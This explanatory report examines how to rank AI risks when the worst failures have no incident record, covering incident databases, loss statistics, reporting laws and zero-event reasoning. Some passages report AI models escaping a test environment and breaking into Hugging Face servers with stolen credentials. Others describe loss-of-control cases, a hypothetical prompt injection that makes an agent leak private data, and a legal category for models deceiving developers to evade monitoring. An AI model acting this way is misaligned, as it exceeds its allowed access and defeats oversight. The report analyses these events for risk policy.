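# Prioritizing AI risks when the worst failures have no incident record

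## Incident records and the failures missing from them

Risk prioritization means deciding which possible harms should get money, staff and rules first when there is not enough for all of them. For artificial intelligence, regulators, funders, developers and insurers make most of these decisions, and they have much more evidence about some harms than others. AI systems have already played a part in well over a thousand documented harms, including deepfake scams, robotaxi collisions, fabricated citations in court filings and wrongful arrests after false facial-recognition matches. The failures that worry many researchers most, with deaths in the thousands or losses on the scale of a national economy, have not happened, so a ranking based only on incident counts would leave them out regardless of their probability.

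The *incident record* is the collection of reports on past AI harms. It consists mainly of public databases that draw on news reports and follow aviation's example. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that aviation separates accidents, which involve substantial damage or loss of life, from incidents, which substantially raise the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident unless it burns someone, which makes it an accident. Investigators archive both, which is part of the reason deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The AI databases use "incident" more loosely, to cover events that caused harm and some that nearly did.

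### What counts as an AI incident

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment where "an AI system is implicated". The harm need only be alleged because the editors record what public sources report and do not rule on every factual claim. A system is not "implicated" if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it, so a leak of AI training data through ordinary bad access controls does not qualify. A near harm requires a dangerous chain of events that something outside the system interrupted. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not.

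The threshold for severity is low. A corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension can qualify, but routine downtime or a user's annoyance does not by itself, because the harm must go beyond ordinary inconvenience. The more important rule for ranking risks is that the editors normally exclude thought experiments, forecasts and speculative scenarios, along with model errors that never leave testing. That rule took shape in 2022, when reports of unrealized risks were piling up in the review queue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) called the incident definition "eventy" and created a second category, the *issue*, for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. One example was the finding that slight changes to street signs can fool machine-learning systems, which was classed as an issue because nobody had yet exploited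 the weakness.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* makes a similar distinction. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an *AI hazard*. Near harms therefore count as hazards in the OECD scheme but as incidents in the other, so the two schemes' totals are not directly comparable.

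### The three main public sources

The AI Incident Database belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit set up to run it. Anyone can submit a published report, and editors then decide whether it describes a new event or adds to an existing entry. Much of the work falls to one person, lead editor Daniel Atherton, whom the database credits with 902 new incidents, compared with 93 for the next named contributor. The collection held slightly over 400 incidents in December 2022. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that reported incidents then rose 50% a year until 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 passed the 2024 total. By mid-November 2026 the newest entry was number 1828, though the true count is somewhat lower because editors retire duplicate numbers.

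Two neighboring entries from that month show how much incidents vary. In Incident 1825, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, scraped a stone wall and hurt nobody on board. In Incident 1824, a Taiwanese romance-scam ring allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least $28 million. Each counts as one incident. The 148 entries that Atherton (2026) described in *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026 are more typical. They include 27 on scams and impersonation, 25 on political influence, 19 on errors in legal and other formal records, and 18 on robots and vehicles. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research.

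One entry can stand for a scrape or for thousands of victims, so a count of entries is of little use without some measure of severity. The fields that editors fill in for a new entry do not include severity, which comes from an add-on classification by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, two annotators classify each incident independently before peer review.

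The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is almost entirely automated. An OECD expert group started it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. A commercial news service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. For each incident or hazard, another model uses the top three articles to write a summary and assign a harm type and severity rating.

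In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. One reason is that the monitor counts some warnings as hazards. On December 2, it listed Elon Musk's remarks that AI might drive humanity extinct as a hazard, with "Physical (death)" as the harm type. The extinction scenario therefore appears in the record only as a news item about someone's concern. The entry doesn't estimate how likely extinction is, and more entries like it would only measure how often people voice the worry.

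The MIT AI Incident Tracker scores entries from the AI Incident Database and collects no incidents itself, so agreement between the two doesn't corroborate either one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* put the tracker's size at 1,600 incidents in November 2026. A language-model system built by the company Arcola AI uses the reports on each incident to rate its harm in 13 categories, from physical injury to damage to public knowledge, on a five-level scale from Negligible to Catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* notes that a scale for single incidents cannot capture diffuse harms, such as labor displacement, that build up across many events.

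The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of its severity scale, in which two people with backgrounds in AI research independently rated 10 incidents on an earlier, ten-category version. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which by convention counts as only "fair". Several language models agreed with the pair's later consensus at least as well as the two had agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the models, but the limited agreement between the two people is a reason for caution about the scale. Ten incidents is a tiny sample, but on this evidence a gap of one severity level between two risks should not decide which gets funded.

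### The failures that the record lacks

For this ranking problem, the worst AI failures are of three kinds. *Mass-casualty misuse* would include someone using an AI system to help make and release a biological weapon. A *large infrastructure failure* might be a long outage of power or payments across a whole country. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop them. An *unrecorded catastrophe* is a possible failure that would cause very large harm and has no example in the incident record. At full scale, all three kinds are unrecorded catastrophes.

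Incident databases do record smaller events that partly resemble the worst failures. Incident 1487 in the AI Incident Database concerns an allegation that ChatGPT aided the planning of a mass shooting at Florida State University. Incident 1492 is a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly implicated. The OECD's list includes an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organizations and led to temporary shutdowns of public services.

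Small cases of loss of control have become plentiful. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. One prominent critic of AI development called the incident a "warning shot" (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). That month the Loss of Control Observatory, a British monitoring project that relies on users' posts on X, logged more than 300 cases, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). By September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic model behavior, most with no known real-world harm, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) for the news site Axios.

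The MIT AI Risk Initiative offers a filter for incidents that caused "severe or catastrophic harm". "Catastrophic" here is the top grade on a scale for events that have already happened, so an incident can receive that grade and still be far smaller than the failures described above.

### The vocabulary of rates and losses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists discovering new risks and estimating risks for insurance policies among the purposes of incident records. Estimating risks requires a few terms, most of them from insurance. The figures below are made up.

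- A *base rate* is how often a kind of event has happened per year or per use, taken from past cases. If robotaxis had 30 collisions in 10 million trips, the base rate is 30 ÷ 10 = 3 collisions per million trips.
- *Exposure* is the amount of use, or the people and property, through which a harm could occur. Multiplied by a base rate it gives an expected number of events: 3 per million trips × 50 million trips = 150 collisions. Incident databases list the collisions and not the trips, so an analyst has to find the exposure elsewhere.
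- The *return period* is the average time between events of at least a given size. For rare events it is roughly 1 divided by the yearly chance: 1 ÷ 0.005 = 200 years. It is not a timetable. A 1-in-200-year event can come next year, and the chance of at least one in any given 200 years is only about 63%.
- *Average annual loss* is the expected loss per year, summed over all events weighted by their yearly rates. Ten small events a year at $2 million each, plus a $3 billion event with a yearly rate of 0.01, come to 10 × $2 million + 0.01 × $3 billion = $50 million. More than half of that comes from an event that most analysts would never see in their careers.
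- *Base-rate triage* means ranking risks by how often, and how badly, they appear in the incident record. A risk with 40 recorded cases a year at $500,000 each scores 40 × $500,000 = $20 million, and outranks one with 5 cases at $2 million each, which scores $10 million. A risk with no recorded cases scores zero.

### An invented example with two risks

In a hypothetical example, risk A causes 500 incidents a year at $1 million each, an average annual loss of $500 million. Risk B has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a single $500 billion loss. Its average annual loss is 0.005 × $500 billion = $2.5 billion, five times that of A.

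Even a complete and accurate five-year record would probably lead an analyst to rank Risk A first and leave Risk B out. The record would contain about 2,500 incidents of Risk A, enough to estimate its frequency with a standard error of about 2% if the incidents occur independently. The probability that Risk B does not occur in those five years is 0.995⁵, or about 97.5%, so the record would probably contain no incidents of it.

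The estimate is also wrong in the other 2.5% of cases. If B strikes once during the five years, the record shows $500 billion over five years, or $100 billion a year, which is forty times the true average. Any five-year record therefore gives a figure for B that is either zero or far too high. Waiting for a longer record helps only slowly, since even a fifty-year record would have about a 78% chance of missing B. That calculation assumes the yearly chance stays fixed for half a century, which is hard to believe of any risk from a fast-changing technology.

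None of this shows that B is a real risk. Its $2.5 billion is the product of two invented numbers, and the result changes with the numbers chosen. At a yearly chance of 0.1%, B's average annual loss equals A's; at 0.05%, it is half of A's. Somebody with a different cause to promote could propose a Risk C, with a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss. Its average annual loss would be $10 billion, which would put it first on the list. Five years without such a loss would be unsurprising under any of these figures, so the incident record can't show which is right. If analysts accept such numbers without scrutiny, whoever writes down the largest loss can put their risk first, and Risk A, which does hurt 500 people or firms each year, moves down the list. The proponent of a risk like B should therefore have to set out the chain of events that leads to the loss, show where the probability comes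 from, and name in advance the findings that would lower it.

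## Ranking AI harms by recorded incidents

The five-year record in the invented example included every incident of Risk A, but real AI records are far from complete. Entries for a harm can increase because people report more of the incidents, more people use the systems, or each use does more harm. An analyst who cannot separate these explanations may move a harm up the list only because newspapers are covering it more. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate them that draws on epidemiology, where investigators also face patchy reporting and populations of unknown size.

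### Turning a count into a trend

The analyst starts with a *monitoring question*, which names a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event to count and a timeframe. For example, "Are driverless cars dangerous?" becomes "Among driverless cars, per million miles on US public roads, how many incidents with injury or property damage occur each calendar year?" The wording determines which incidents are counted. A question about teenagers who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot excludes all adults, as well as teenagers who survived a suicide attempt. If a database has many such partial matches and few full ones, the question is probably too narrow.

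The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. A direct count from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports, is best. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources such as surveys and user numbers, or asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts reach no consensus, the analyst should give no estimate. Incident databases usually give only a minimum for harm, because many harms are never recorded in them.

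Driverless cars show why the separation matters. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. It recorded 537 such incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven more than tripled, from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 incidents per million miles to about 5.4 even though the count nearly doubled.

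The 2025 mileage is the uncertain part of this calculation. Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated it from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator. They assumed Waymo's market share was midway between two estimates, 49% and 68%. Using only the lower share gives about 4.4 incidents per million miles, and using only the higher share gives about 7.5. The rate fell in both cases.

Together, the trends in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure place a harm in one of four trajectories:

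| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: keep watching, in case safeguards fail | Escalating: act urgently and look for causes |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding: continue as before | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |

A harm is *unclassifiable* if the evidence does not establish the direction of either trend. Because the estimates are rough, the analyst also gives each one an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. A simulation then draws values from these ranges many times and converts the results into a weight for each trajectory, moving weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt. For driverless cars, the simulation gives "mitigating" a weight of 91%. This figure is subjective because it depends on uncertainty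 factors that the analyst chooses by judgment.

Trajectories also leave out the size of a harm, so they can't rank harms on their own. A harm classed as mitigating can be enormous and still growing if use grows faster than safety improves. Someone dividing a budget should still rank harms by their estimated yearly total, weighted by severity, and use trajectories to judge which harms are likely to move up or down the list.

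### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked case concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues compared how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 contained a response that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

A language model first searched the AI Incident Database and gave each matching entry a range for the number of harms it described. It found two matches in 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 in 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thinking, and three reported safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful answers. The other three were composites, which describe a general pattern instead of one event.

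Two of those composites account for the vast majority of the harms counted for 2025. One drew on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas designed to promote various harms, including suicide. With them, the 2025 total is between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Comparing that total with the two harms counted for 2024 would suggest that the problem grew at least 5,000-fold in a year.

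The OECD's monitor had a different weakness, in that most of its matches were composites or duplicates. Matches rose from eight to 77, but removing the composites and duplicates left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplicates arise partly because the monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit that is reported again a month later can become a new entry.

For a better estimate, the researchers used OpenAI's October 2025 report that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to US users of all chatbots, who grew from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and estimated roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They also used OpenAI's tests of how often its models respond badly in such conversations to infer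 a failure rate of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October onward.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms counted in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases left after cleaning the OECD entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
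| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Harm grew more slowly than exposure, so the case counts as mitigating. In the simulation, the mitigating trajectory had a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

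The classification has a narrower base than the table suggests, because it depends on one company's tests of its own models, which used deliberately challenging conversations. The researchers multiplied the number of conversations by OpenAI's failure rates, so the user numbers mostly cancel out when harm is divided by exposure. The fall from 60% to 33% is the fall in OpenAI's failure rate, averaged over each year's conversations. Applying those results to every other chatbot is a large assumption, since OpenAI's share of users was shrinking and role-playing services popular with teenagers may respond quite differently. The case is fair evidence that ChatGPT improved but weak evidence about other chatbots, though it is still much more informative than a 5,000-fold increase produced by two database entries.

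### The case for ranking by recorded harm

A regulator who ranks AI harms by recorded incidents spends money on harms that already have victims. The regulator can establish that chatbots sometimes respond badly to suicidal people, and can count driverless-car crashes, without relying on a forecast. Spending on speculative dangers leaves less money to help these victims.

Investigators can also find out why a recorded harm happened. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a study of the crash in which a self-driving vehicle first killed a pedestrian. Regulators had published detailed investigations, which allowed the study to identify 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the culture of the organizations involved. The same kind of inquiry is possible for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions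 and then sends a user's private data to a stranger. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) would trace the leak to both the malicious page and the agent's poor filtering of what it reads. These causes suggest two remedies, blocking such sites and filtering the agent's input better.

So far this is mostly unrealized. Investigators need activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the system used, which news reports seldom contain. The AI Incident Database has asked companies to supply the missing information since 2023, but by March 2025 only 5.8% of new incidents had an official response, according to Richards and colleagues.

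When harms are recorded, it is also easier to check whether a remedy worked. A city that tightens its rules for driverless cars can compare crashes per mile before and after. Disclosure alone may help. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. This kind of check wouldn't work for Risk B in the earlier example. If a safety program cut its yearly chance from 0.5% to 0.25%, the probability of five years without an incident would rise only from 97.5% to 98.8%, so five such years would be little evidence that the program had worked.

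The last argument for ranking by recorded incidents is that it avoids the problem of the invented Risk C, because a ranker cannot make up crash reports. The ranker still has to make choices, such as how to word the monitoring question and whether to keep composite entries, but a critic can rerun the count with different choices and see what changes. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that one question takes an hour or two to work through, so checking a rival's ranking takes little time.

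These arguments are strongest for harms that are frequent, have a stable mechanism and have measurable exposure. Frequency matters because small counts are noisy. For independent incidents, the relative standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the count, so it is 10% for 100 incidents and 50% for four. Stability matters because last year's rate is useful only if the system still fails in the same way. Driverless-car crashes meet the conditions fairly well. Chatbot responses to suicidal users are frequent, but OpenAI's estimated failure rate fell by a factor of seven within 2025, so the 2025 average is a poor guide to 2026.

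Deliberate misuse is usually hard to classify because nobody knows the exposure, meaning the number of attempts behind each success. Attackers don't disclose their attempts, and many failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Recorded breaches at such firms had fallen from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector had risen from 927 to 1,300. They attributed the fall mainly to changes in who contributed data and declined to classify the harm. They could not classify deepfake investment scams either. This gap is serious because Allmendinger and colleagues attributed 43% of the 9,001 incidents they collected from three public databases to malicious actors and misuse. For this group, the largest among recorded harms, analysts often can't tell from the number of cases whether the danger per attempt is growing.

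### What the databases lose

A harm has to pass through several stages before it becomes an entry, and Mengesha and colleagues describe them as a funnel. Different harms drop out at each stage:

- *Detection.* Somebody has to notice the harm. If a credit-scoring model penalizes people in certain postcodes, a rejected applicant sees one refusal and has no view of the pattern.
- *Attribution.* Somebody has to recognize that AI was involved. In 2025 the FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud, and only about 4,400 of them mentioned AI. Yet some 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media.
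- *Recording.* A record has to exist and survive. Private conversations and lightly regulated industries leave few records that an outsider could find.
- *Disclosure.* The record has to reach someone willing to report it. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, governments withhold some terrorism cases, and victims may be ashamed. In older US surveys, only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.
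- *Capture.* A database has to pick up the report. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit stories that they happen to read, which favors English-language news and dramatic events.

A case must then fit the database's definition of an incident. Losses compound across the five listed stages. Suppose half the cases of one harm get through each stage, and 90% of the cases of another. About 3% of the first harm's cases (0.5⁵) and 59% of the second's (0.9⁵) would enter the database. If both harms were equally common, the more visible one would have about 19 times as many entries.

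Incomplete recording is a bigger problem for rankings than for trends. If a database captures the same 3% of a harm's incidents every year, its entries still rise and fall in proportion to the actual incidents. But ranking requires comparing different harms, and the database may capture a different share of each. Trends also become unreliable when the captured share changes over time. Chatbot suicides became a prominent news story in 2025, which probably explains part of the jump from eight OECD entries to 77.

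The best current evidence on the disclosure stage comes from companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must warn investors of important risks. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with the filings the companies involved made before and after each one. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

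The filings named the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of news and concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The filings of Alphabet, Google's parent, included a matching risk for the chatbot incident but not for the Turkish one. The paper's explanation is that companies disclose harms that could cost them money, and damage spread across the public rarely gives any one person a legal claim.

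Disclosure has improved quickly for some harms. The share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for harms to society it has stayed above 95%. All 1,901 incidents came from existing databases, so the study cannot show how many harms those databases miss. It also leaves out companies that file nothing with the SEC, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The study does show which harms are reported almost entirely by journalists and researchers, and a low count for those harms is only weak evidence that they are rare.

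### What the law makes companies report

Mandatory reporting can capture many incidents that would otherwise go unrecorded. Crash figures for driverless cars exist because a regulator requires reports of incidents as minor as certain kinds of property damage, and outsiders can use the data. AI laws have so far only partly adopted this model.

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice on draft guidance. The law firm Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. Article 55 requires providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest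 potential for wide harm to report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish the two sets of reports.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

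- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

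Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from January 2027 the state will publish only a yearly summary, anonymized and aggregated. New York's RAISE Act also takes effect in January 2027. The New York State Senate's amended text has the same four categories, a 72-hour deadline and a similar summary from 2028. These summaries may show that incidents occurred, but they are unlikely to be detailed enough for an outsider to calculate a rate.

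Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A developer may discover such a theft within hours, yet California's definition does not count it as a critical safety incident until someone has died or been injured. That harm would occur on the thief's computers or in the outside world, where the developer cannot see it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue for reporting before any harm occurs when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. They compare this with the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox at once. They find the same gap in the EU Act's definition of a serious incident, with a partial exception for violations of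 fundamental rights.

California has four categories of reportable incident, and only the one on deception doesn't require harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but this would meet the definition of loss of control only if somebody had died or been hurt. Otherwise, whether OpenAI had to report it would probably depend on whether the models had deceived the company and on how one classifies the test they were in.

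Harms that build up slowly can also escape the rules. At one point in the incident that Gomez and colleagues examined, users of the chatbot Grok were generating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour. Each image falls far below California's threshold, and the law doesn't provide for adding them up. EU rules for banks, by contrast, require firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause. For continuous harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying how banks monitor fraud, by agreeing on a normal level of losses and issuing an alert when losses rise abnormally above it. That would require the same exposure data as a good monitoring question, and developers hold most of it.

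New York nearly adopted a broader rule. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version the legislature passed in 2025, which required developers to report the theft or escape of model weights if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no one had been hurt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill too vague for the duties it imposed. The amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's law and removed the earlier reporting trigger.

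The governor had a point about one part of the old text, which covered any model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", subject to the same test of increased risk. Tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behavior were under investigation by September 2026, and developers and officials could have spent much of their time arguing over which ones qualified. The theft of a frontier model's weights is a far more definite event. A duty to report it on discovery would probably add few reports and would give the authorities a chance to act before anyone used the stolen model.

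## What a record with no catastrophes can and cannot show

Stricter reporting rules would fill many gaps in the counts of common AI harms, but the count would remain zero for kinds of catastrophe that have never happened. That zero is a measurement, and an analyst can work out how much evidence it provides about the risk.

### What zero events rule out

As keyhole surgery became popular, some surgeons reported long series of operations without a death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) warned them against concluding from this that the technique was safe. They recommended the *rule of three*, which Hanley had explained to doctors in 1983.

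Suppose each operation carries a risk p. The chance that n independent operations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The rule finds the risk at which a clean series would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch and colleagues found no major blood-vessel injury that led to death or loss of a limb in any of the published series they checked. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

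The same reasoning works for events spread over time. If catastrophes occur independently at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper bound on λ of about 3/T. Five years without a catastrophe therefore give an upper bound of 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 catastrophes a year. Lowering the bound to 0.5% a year, the chance assumed for the invented Risk B, would take 3 ÷ 0.005 = 600 years without a catastrophe.

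A bound of 0.6 a year is so loose that it may seem worthless, but the same five years do count against some beliefs. Suppose an analyst starts with five possible rates and thinks them equally likely. Multiplying each starting weight by the chance of five clean years, then rescaling so that the weights add up to 100%, gives the new weights:

| Catastrophes per year | Chance of five clean years | Weight before | Weight after |
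|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 20% | 31.4% |
| 0.005 | 97.5% | 20% | 30.8% |
| 0.05 | 77.9% | 20% | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 36.8% | 20% | 11.6% |
| 0.6 | 5.0% | 20% | 1.6% |

The analyst's average rate falls from 0.17 to 0.05 a year, so anyone who predicted a catastrophe every year or two has lost a good deal of credibility. But the analyst still gives almost equal weight to rates of 0.001 and 0.005 a year. Risk B's expected harm equals Risk A's at the lower rate and is five times as large at the higher one.

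Splitting the world into smaller units does not lower the worldwide bound. Five years without a nationwide AI-caused blackout in 200 countries make 1,000 country-years, so the bound for one country is 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3% a year. Multiplying that by 200 countries gives 0.6 blackouts a year worldwide again. The 0.3% figure would still help a national regulator if the countries were independent trials, but countries whose power grids rely on the same few AI models are not independent, because one flaw could affect many of them at once.

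The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. People would notice a blackout or a massacre, though investigators might miss AI's role in it. Five years without a known theft of a frontier model's weights is weaker evidence, because a careful thief would leave few signs.

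### How much the answer depends on the prior

A record with no catastrophes can put an upper bound on their rate, but calculating an average annual loss requires a single estimate of the rate to multiply by the loss per catastrophe. With no events to count, that estimate depends heavily on the *prior*, the analyst's beliefs about the rate before seeing the data.

For a steady rate, a convenient family of priors treats earlier knowledge as if it were a previous record of *a* events in *b* years. After *T* more years without an event, the average estimate of the rate is *a* ÷ (*b* + *T*). Analysts who want to assume no earlier knowledge set *b* to zero, but they disagree about *a*. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, uses *a* = 1 and gives 1/*T*. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, uses *a* = 0.5 and gives 0.5/*T*. After five years without a catastrophe, these estimates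 are 0.2 and 0.1 catastrophes a year, so Risk B's average annual loss would be either $100 billion or $50 billion. Both are at least twenty times the $2.5 billion in the original example, and no data favor one over the other.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found the same sensitivity in medical data and concluded that such priors cannot make an analysis objective. Their main example is a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissues visible in scans. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and the first 167 patients to receive the new one had none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. Winkler and colleagues started from the old agent's risk and allowed a 5% chance that the new risk was more than five times as high. With that prior, the bound after 167 patients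 without a serious reaction was 0.11%, and the average estimate was 0.022%.

An analyst of AI risks can do the same, but has no old agent to start from. Suppose two analysts both begin with a rate of 0.5% a year for Risk B. One holds it loosely, as if it came from 0.05 events in 10 years, and the other holds it firmly, as if it came from 0.5 events in 100 years. After five years without an event, the loose estimate falls to 0.05 ÷ 15 = 0.33%, and the firm one to 0.5 ÷ 105 = 0.48%. Both estimates depend more on the prior than on the five-year record, so a reader should ask where the prior came from before asking how long the record is.

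Analysts who use the upper bound as their estimate out of caution can end up underestimating a danger. Winkler and colleagues show this with the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that bound as the rate makes a false alarm look more likely and gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Winkler and colleagues' own estimate, 1 false positive in 14,000, gives a 5.3% chance.

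Using the upper bound in a ranking causes a different problem, since the short observation period alone would give any imagined disaster the same 0.6. Risk B would have an annual loss of 0.6 × $500 billion = $300 billion, and Risk C, the made-up $10 trillion disaster, would have one of $6 trillion. Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, explains that they apply the rule of three to side effects that first appear after a drug goes on sale, and that this can make the effects look more common than they are. Official guidance still prefers the rule, according to the review, to frequencies based on voluntary reports, which also make up most of the entries in AI incident databases.

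### When a few events carry most of the loss

Even a harm with a thousand recorded incidents is subject to these problems if its losses have a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the expected loss.

The standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^a. Here m is the smallest loss that counts, and the exponent a sets how quickly large losses become rare. With a = 2, losses above $2 million are a quarter as common as losses above $1 million. With a = 1.1, they are nearly half as common. Three steps give the share of expected loss that a record of n events will typically miss:

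1. The typical largest of n events is the size that one event in n exceeds. Solving n × (m/x)^a = 1 gives x = m × n^(1/a).
2. If a is greater than 1, losses larger than x make up a share (m/x)^(a−1) of the expected loss.
3. Putting the first result into the second gives a share of n^((1−a)/a).

| Exponent a | Typical largest of 1,000 events, as a multiple of m | Share of expected loss above it | Same share for 10,000 events |
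|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 534 | 53% | 43% |
| 1.2 | 316 | 32% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 32 | 3% | 1% |

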